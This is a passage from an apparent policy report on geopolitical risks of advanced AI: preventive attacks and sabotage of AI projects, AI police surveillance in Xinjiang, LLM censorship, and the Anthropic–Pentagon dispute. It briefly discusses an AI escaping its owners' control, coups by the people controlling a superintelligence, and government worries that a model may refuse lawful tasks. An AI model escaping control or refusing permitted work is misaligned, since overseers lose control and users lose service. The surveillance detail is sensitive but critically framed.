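In a RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They thought an attack was more likely from a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep others from getting it than from a state trying to stop the first AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The greater risk from a state that already has AGI fits the example above, since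 a state with superior weapons expects a war to do it less harm and may fear losing its lead as much as its rival fears falling behind.

Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, points out that RAND's work makes it unclear whether people who advise governments about AI should tell leaders how powerful it may become, because leaders who believe them have more reason to attack.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to RAND's low estimate. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union, which was not interested. President Lyndon Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981, and preventing an Iranian bomb was one of the aims of the 2026 war. But China and the United States, unlike Iraq and Iran when they were attacked, have nuclear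 weapons with which to retaliate.

### Why informed rivals might prefer restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They accept the assumptions, made by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

A race to build superintelligence would create a serious risk of war. China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the significance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked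 to the Soviet Union. The rivals might also hold back if they expected to win the race, but then it would be so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

Even a state that avoided war could lose control of the AI system it built. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain that much power before rivals caught up, leaving engineers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the project would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. They could use it to carry out a coup, which in the United States might end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

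Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative game, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is more than one in nine, so a state needs very little trust in its rival, but only because winning alone is worth just 2. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did.

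The argument therefore works only if governments believe that the winner would probably end up worse off than under mutual restraint. A government that trusts its engineers and does not fear a coup may not believe this. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational because the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. To change that decision, an agreement would have to convince the United States that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent.

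### How inspectors could check a limit

Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is obeying an agreement may also learn things that would help in an attack. According to research by Jane Vaynman, Tristan Volpe and Andrew Coe that Katzke and Futerman draw on, agreements work best when the forbidden technology looks different from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition.

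Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to check. It would need specialised chips and the largest data centres, which satellites can see without revealing secrets. No economy would yet depend on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls on the chips themselves could catch some of what satellites miss. States could also keep their training computers apart from those that run military AI, so inspectors of one would learn little about the other.

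Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI program could examine the code and commands at a rival's data centre and report only whether the project broke the rules. They admit that this is speculative. Each side would need to trust that the other had not tampered with the program or given it false code.

Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful. Their chapter for Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are too similar and too closely connected to inspect safely. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets.

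Their proposal would do more to limit military AI than to stop a superintelligence project, which could run on ordinary commercial computers. Satellites can count data centres but cannot show whether one is answering customers' questions or training the next model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would get harder if better methods reduced the computing power needed or let developers spread training over many sites. Verification looks feasible for a giant, separate government project, but the leading developers are companies, and it looks much harder for a company whose AI gradually takes over its own research.

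Katzke and Futerman stress that a treaty could tolerate some uncertainty, because a state that benefits from restraint has little reason to cheat. Sabotage under MAIM requires more precise information, since the attacker has to know what to attack and when.

### What could go wrong with MAIM

A state cannot sabotage a project it doesn't notice in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges that China would probably have time to respond if the final advance to superintelligence took months or years, but that an unexpected breakthrough could take it by surprise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, warns that there may be no single, observable moment when AGI arrives.

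Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are very easy to spy on. That may be true now, but a government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would tighten security. Its rivals would then know less about the project just as it became more dangerous, and might attack it because they assumed the worst.

The red lines are also unclear. Rivals would have to agree on how much research an AI system may do before the project counts as an attempt at superintelligence, and no standard measure of this exists. The proposal's defenders reply that governments should state their responses in advance and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Mueller's chapter points out that a rival can safely go right up to a precise red line. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to decide, and American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out their threats over the past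 decade.

Sabotage may not work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but North Korea now has a nuclear arsenal, and the cyberattacks on Iran did not prevent a war between it and the United States and Israel. An AI project may recover faster than a nuclear one, because engineers can restore a damaged model from a copy, whereas wrecked centrifuges take time to replace.

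Secret sabotage may also fail to deter because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. This is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues like it, and it does reduce the risk of retaliation, but engineers who blame a software bug will fix it and start again. A government could also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

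The danger of war grows if hacking stops working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and computer security could make secret sabotage nearly impossible. States could then threaten a project only with missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. Following the advice to build data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from such a strike, but it might also make leaders more willing to order one.

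Critics of MAIM have proposed ways to make attacks less attractive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls on the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not depend on who reaches AGI first.

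Making data centres resilient to attack conflicts with MAIM, which works only as long as each side can cripple the other's projects. If resilience makes American data centres safe from China, China loses its means of deterring an American bid for superintelligence. Resilience is the better policy if Fearon is right that superintelligence cannot defeat nuclear deterrence. If he is wrong, it could leave China to choose between submission and a much larger attack.

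MAIM is most convincing as an account of what states might do by default. They already hack each other and would be unlikely to stop if they thought a rival was about to become all-powerful. MAIM is much less convincing as a source of stability, because that would require clear red lines, good information and sabotage that works without starting a war, and these conditions do not yet exist.

### The case for racing

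The opposing view is that the United States should build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote in 2024 that its owners would have "complete dominance" over those without it. If that is true, losing the race to China could mean living under Chinese rule. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

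Supporters also argue that a clear lead is good for safety, because a state that is two years ahead can spend one of those years making its system safe and still be ahead. They doubt that China would keep an agreement or that anyone could catch it cheating. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, they argue, American restraint would only let China win.

Sarah Kreps argues for speed on different grounds in the RAND collection. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states have to guess at each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. In the same volume Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, replies that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that this will do more damage as their systems become more powerful. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which governments are unlikely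 to allow in a race they think will decide their survival.

The argument about safety also has a problem, because a small lead leaves no time for caution, while a lead large enough to allow a year's delay is large enough to make a rival consider an attack. To delay safely, a state would need a large lead that its rivals did not recognise.

Much depends on whether China is racing. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the main goal of Chinese AI developers, as it is for those in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then steal or copy it and put it to better use. If so, an open American race could give China a reason to start racing too.

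It is also doubtful that the first state to build AGI would dominate. CNAS argues that this state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using them. If so, falling behind temporarily would not be fatal, and neither side would have much reason to risk a race or a preventive attack.

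RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choice mathematically and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. This fits Katzke and Futerman's game, where fear of what happens to the winner makes restraint worthwhile. But such models cannot show how large the dangers are, which is mainly what the two camps disagree about.

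On balance, the case for an all-out race to superintelligence is weaker than the case for staying competitive. The United States can keep a lead in ordinary AI, and in the chips that AI needs, without a crash programme to build superintelligence. Good evidence that China had such a programme would give the United States a reason to start its own, and better monitoring would help to show whether China has one.

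### What governments have done since

No government has publicly adopted MAIM or said what kind of AI project it would attack. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, but the plan is mostly about innovation. NIPP (2026), a think tank that favours a harder line on China, criticises the plan for mentioning China only twice and ignoring Beijing's political aims. The Pentagon declared in its AI Acceleration Strategy that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief, but the strategy is mainly about putting existing AI to military use.

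According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But the two governments have not announced any limit on superintelligence projects or any way to inspect them.

The idea of attacking data centres reached a wider audience in August 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote in the CNAS report that the United States should hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's options, which resemble the steps in MAIM. According to Stokes, cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option and a last resort.

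*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese Communist Party-owned *Global Times*, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed how close CNAS is to the US government. It did not treat the idea as an offer of mutual deterrence or say what China would do about an American project. If the editorial reflects official thinking, the shared understanding that Hendrycks and colleagues want is a long way off.

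Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 conflict, and TechRadar reports that this knocked some American military capabilities offline. Iran was already at war with the United States, so the attack is weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project. But it does show that even a much weaker country can reach the buildings such a project would depend on.

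## Police surveillance with AI in China

Police in China already use AI every day to watch the population. The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, a region in the far west where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Leaked files and a copy of the police software show how it works. A study of facial recognition across China tests whether such tools reduce protest.

### How the Xinjiang platform flags a person

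Riots in Xinjiang killed hundreds of people in July 2009. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cites three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. They said officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the government regarded as separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. The region's police and government databases were separate, so the regional government set out to combine them with bank, railway and phone company records in one central database.

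The main system that does this is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), supplied by a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC. The fullest account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 copy of the phone app that officers use with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The investigators could not log in or access the central computers, so they learned what officers were asked to do through the app but much less about how the platform selected its targets.

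The platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries, as well as from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's blood type and height. The platform files all of this under the person's national identity number.

The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. They include people who have returned from abroad, stopped using a smartphone or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", and people who seldom use their front door. It also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The system also raises alerts when, for example, the driver who fills a car with petrol is not its registered owner, or when it loses track of a phone.

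An officer then receives an "investigative mission" through the app. If a household has used too much electricity, the officer visits, asks why and picks a reason from a menu, such as new appliances or renovation. The officer also records whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers can receive alerts with instructions to collect information about a person, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

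Much of this surveillance needs little AI. Human Rights Watch found that many alerts seemed to follow simple rules such as "if this, then investigate", but could not tell whether the central system did anything more advanced. Kang describes 100-point scores used in Xinjiang that deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or just being Uyghur. These scores could be calculated by hand. The AI is mainly in the cameras, which recognise faces and number plates to supply data for the rules.

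### What officers did with the alerts

In one week, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, according to the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's secret *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (June 2017).

| What happened to those flagged | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
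| Police could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Excluding people the police could not yet detain, 87 per cent of those flagged were sent to a camp or put in criminal detention. Police officers checked each case, as officers did with targets in the Iran war, but seldom cleared anyone. Outcomes still varied somewhat between local forces. Police in Hotan put 17 per cent of the people flagged there in criminal detention, while police in Kashgar, where five times as many people were flagged, reported none.

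A second leak gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Another entry was for a man who had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 per cent of cases, and four in five of those people were on the list because of something a relative or contact had done.

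The system also used a lot of labour. The Xinjiang authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households since 2014, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. AI may change this later, but in Xinjiang the platform created work for a large staff, and a ruler still needed that staff to obey.

### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the camps were vocational training centres, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime, respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It added that Western countries use the same technology.

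Xinjiang had serious attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital. The government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years, and that no attack had occurred for almost three years.

There are good reasons to think the documents are real. An expert in classified Chinese papers told ICIJ, the journalists' network that published them, that the bulletin and the other leaked files matched the official templates completely. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the Aksu list.

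The government's own figures also make the claim of precise targeting hard to believe. If all 13,000 people arrested were terrorists, they were one in a thousand of the region's Turkic Muslims. A system that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else would still flag ten innocent people for each terrorist. Police who detained nearly everyone flagged would therefore fill the camps mostly with innocent people, even with software far better than the IJOP.

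### Testing whether facial recognition reduces protest

Police treatment of flagged people in Xinjiang doesn't establish whether AI makes a government safer. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this for China as a whole. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

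They then checked whether unrest in a prefecture led its police to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter, and found that it did. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures usually vary), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the study's summary figures, that is about 18 more incidents and roughly 0.7 more contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and jumped just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

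But something else, such as rapid growth, might cause both protests and police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm affects whether people there protest too, and there is no obvious reason it would change police budgets a few months later. When the researchers counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect on purchases was nearly twice as large.

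Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest prefectures had in weather that usually brings people out to protest. Where the police already had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it had less than half its usual effect. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

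Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals did not have the same effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run places buying more technology. Neither earlier unrest nor police recruitment explained the result. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence that AI can replace some of the people a government relies on, which the Xinjiang platform did not do.

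### What the study cannot show

Although the weather was random, police chose how much facial recognition to buy. Those who bought a lot may also have started doing other things that deter protest, such as paying more informers, and the study could not measure all of them.

The result also concerns surges in unrest, not its general level. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of facial recognition was associated with only about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4, and this difference disappeared when the researchers added all their controls. The true effect could be larger, since police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble, but the study doesn't reliably estimate it.

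The incidents of unrest come from news reports, which China censors. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are very similar. But if police with better technology are also better at keeping protests out of the news, some unrest may have happened without being reported.

The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40 per cent of the total there. It covers mostly local disputes, and a government that is good at breaking up protests over wages or land can still fall when its elite splits or its soldiers refuse an order. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that facial recognition probably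 makes it harder for a local protest to start when conditions favour one.

### Language models as censors

Facial recognition can find people, but it can't monitor what they write. A censor who spends ten seconds on each post can read about 2,900 in an eight-hour day, so reading 100 million posts a day would take about 35,000 censors. Keyword filters cost less than censors, but people get around them with puns and misspellings. A language model can recognise a complaint even when it contains no banned words.

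In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples prepared for an AI model, with instructions to flag sensitive posts about subjects such as pollution, labour disputes and Taiwan. One example was a complaint about local police extorting money from business owners. It isn't known who built the system or whether it was used.

OpenAI has found people using ChatGPT for similar work. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that searched Western social media for calls to protest against China. That October it described a user who wanted help planning a system to compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs. In February 2026 it reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics abroad.

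These cases are better evidence of what officials and their suppliers want than of what they have. They are also probably a small sample, drawn from careless users. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and it cannot detect a police force running a Chinese model on its own computers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers were developing models to track opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. If they succeed, minorities will lose some of the privacy they had because few censors could read their languages.

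### Who else buys the technology

Chinese police contracts also help companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a company that won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Export deals were few, though, with 176 among 7,837 companies.

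In later work on the global trade in AI, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in sales from the United States. China has also sold surveillance technology to Iran and Russia, according to Kang. In September 2025 a leak of more than 100,000 files from Geedge Networks showed that the Chinese company had supplied internet censorship and monitoring systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

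A government that buys Chinese surveillance technology does not necessarily get China's results. The Xinjiang platform depends on identity cards that people need for almost everything and on a huge staff to follow up alerts. Myanmar's army is fighting a civil war and cannot send officials into every home.

IBM, Cisco, Oracle and other American companies sold China's police much of their early surveillance equipment. Kang found that some of the marketing material used Communist Party phrases about controlling "key persons". The companies that replied to the Associated Press said they had obeyed the law. Sanctions and public anger slowed sales after 2019, but by then Chinese companies could build on the American technology and replace some of it. Export controls would have had to come much earlier to keep the technology from them.

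### Whether AI misinforms dictators

AI might also weaken a dictator. Frightened people hide what they think, so a ruler who punishes dissent hears less of it, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. In a 2022 essay, *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI makes this problem worse. A program that learns from censored posts and fearful answers will indicate that people are content. If the ruler acts on that finding, the results become new data for the program, whose output then reinforces the regime's mistakes and makes them seem more authoritative.

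Such a ruler might be less secure at home, and might overrate the public's loyalty or the army's strength and start a war that a better-informed leader would avoid.

Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from Xinjiang. An official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led officers to detain drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and to record them as extremists. Being related to an extremist was itself a reason for suspicion, so one false entry could lead to several more. The official also said that officers had too many alerts to check and made up the results. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in the fields, and record that he had as soon as he said yes. The 2017 bulletin described problems with phones registered under false names and people using the documents of the dead, and criticised officers for careless checks.

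Surveys suggest that many Chinese people conceal their political views. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but at most 50 to 70 per cent did when the survey method hid their individual answers from the interviewer. Eddie Yang's *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* found that AI trained to spot political dissent in China became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from outside China, where people write more freely, helped.

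However, the police can sometimes stop dissent by tracking what people do, without knowing what they think. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who have tried about 20 times to reach Beijing to complain about the seizure of their land. The authorities receive their train bookings and phone records, which can reveal their travel plans, and masked men often stop them before they leave. The political scientist Xu Xu found in 2021 that Chinese counties with digital surveillance arrested more activists and spent less on public services, as one would expect if police could identify opponents and officials had less need to please everyone else.

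The protests against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022 are evidence both for and against the effectiveness of police surveillance. They spread to many cities within days, so surveillance had not prevented them or given the leadership enough warning to avoid them. But the police then used phone location data to trace people who had attended, and the protests soon stopped. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

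Repression can work even when a government jails the wrong people. The arrests still frighten everyone else, perhaps more than accurate ones would, because nobody knows how to stay safe. AI seems likely to mislead a dictator about policy and public opinion while still helping the police to find known opponents. The dictator may make bad decisions as a result, but these do little to help the opposition unless people can organise without being seen.

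The legal theorist Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI could escape the control of authoritarian states as easily as that of democracies. No dictatorship has yet lost power this way, and the systems in Xinjiang were far too simple to escape state control.

### Similar tools in democracies, and the limits that matter

The Xinjiang government is right that democracies use such technology. In the United States, the company Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include police, businesses and homeowners' associations. Officers must record a reason for each search, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that many entries are too vague to audit. Informal sharing also lets federal agencies get data that state law would deny them. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and outside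 auditors found that officers had wide freedom to decide when using the vans was justified.

China also has laws against arbitrary detention, but such laws make little difference if the police can ignore them or are exempt from them. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in the detentions in Xinjiang. Russia regulates biometric data but exempts the police and security services. Moscow promoted its metro cameras as a way to pay fares, and by 2022 police had used them to identify and detain 141 people for protesting.

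The limits that have worked came from bodies the police did not control. Amsterdam tested a program to detect welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged more applicants without Dutch nationality, and dropped it after a series of bias audits. In 2020 an English appeal court ruled that police in South Wales had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. Both decisions forced an authority to stop or change what it was doing, though neither banned the technology everywhere, and British police have used facial recognition more since the ruling.

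Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act does not apply to national security. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Government agencies have avoided this requirement by buying similar data from brokers, and AI makes the data more useful because it can search the records of millions of people at once.

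## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over weapons and domestic surveillance

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August, lost in Washington in September, and has asked for a rehearing of the Washington case.

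### From the first contracts to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

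Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see the military's prompts, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon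 contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that month, reportedly using Claude. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying this as the operation that caused trouble between the company and the Pentagon.

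According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else, and nothing to show that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

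The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred this use had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. An officer could reasonably be alarmed when a supplier raises such a question, even if its chief executive later withdraws it.

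### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

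Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close".

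### The government's case

The government's main argument is that it, rather than an unelected company, should decide how the Pentagon uses AI. Voters choose the president, and the president and the defence secretary answer to Congress and the courts. On this view, a software company should no more control how the military uses its product than a rifle maker chooses what soldiers shoot at. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, which would be hard to do in a battle.

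The government also argues that refusals create operational risk, because a model trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse others that a commander needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks courts should give more weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, while 15 supported Anthropic.

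The Pentagon stresses that it asked only for lawful uses. That is a real limit, but the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and disputes over classified work seldom reach a judge.

### The company's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It objected to autonomous killing because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake would be. This objection will weaken if models improve. The claim about reliability would also be easier to test than most arguments in the dispute, since the Pentagon already runs its own trials of each new model.

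The objection to mass surveillance is mainly that the law has not caught up with AI. Suppose an analyst needed half an hour to reconstruct one person's movements and contacts from records the government had bought. Doing that for all 340 million Americans would take 85,000 analysts a full year. The labour this took used to protect people where the law did not, but a model that can read the records removes most of it, and the problem gets worse as models improve.

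Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A supplier that offers to leave has little power to veto those decisions. Still, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which the military was using in the war with Iran. A supplier has some leverage during such a changeover, even if it does not want any.

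### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Congress wrote both laws to protect government computer systems, but their wording differs.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
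| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

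The evidence of motive came largely from the government's own words. Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. In a four-page memo, the only written justification, Michael cited Anthropic's growing hostility in the press as one reason the risk had increased. The Pentagon had raised no security concern about the two limits in the two years they had been in force.

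Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have acted even if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She reasoned that, by that argument, signing would not have protected the company. This is one of her weaker points, because the Pentagon might never have looked for such a risk in a supplier that had agreed to its terms.

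The ruling is stronger on the technology. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government's remaining argument was that a new model might contain flaws that tests miss, which is true of every supplier's models.

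Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers and said the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

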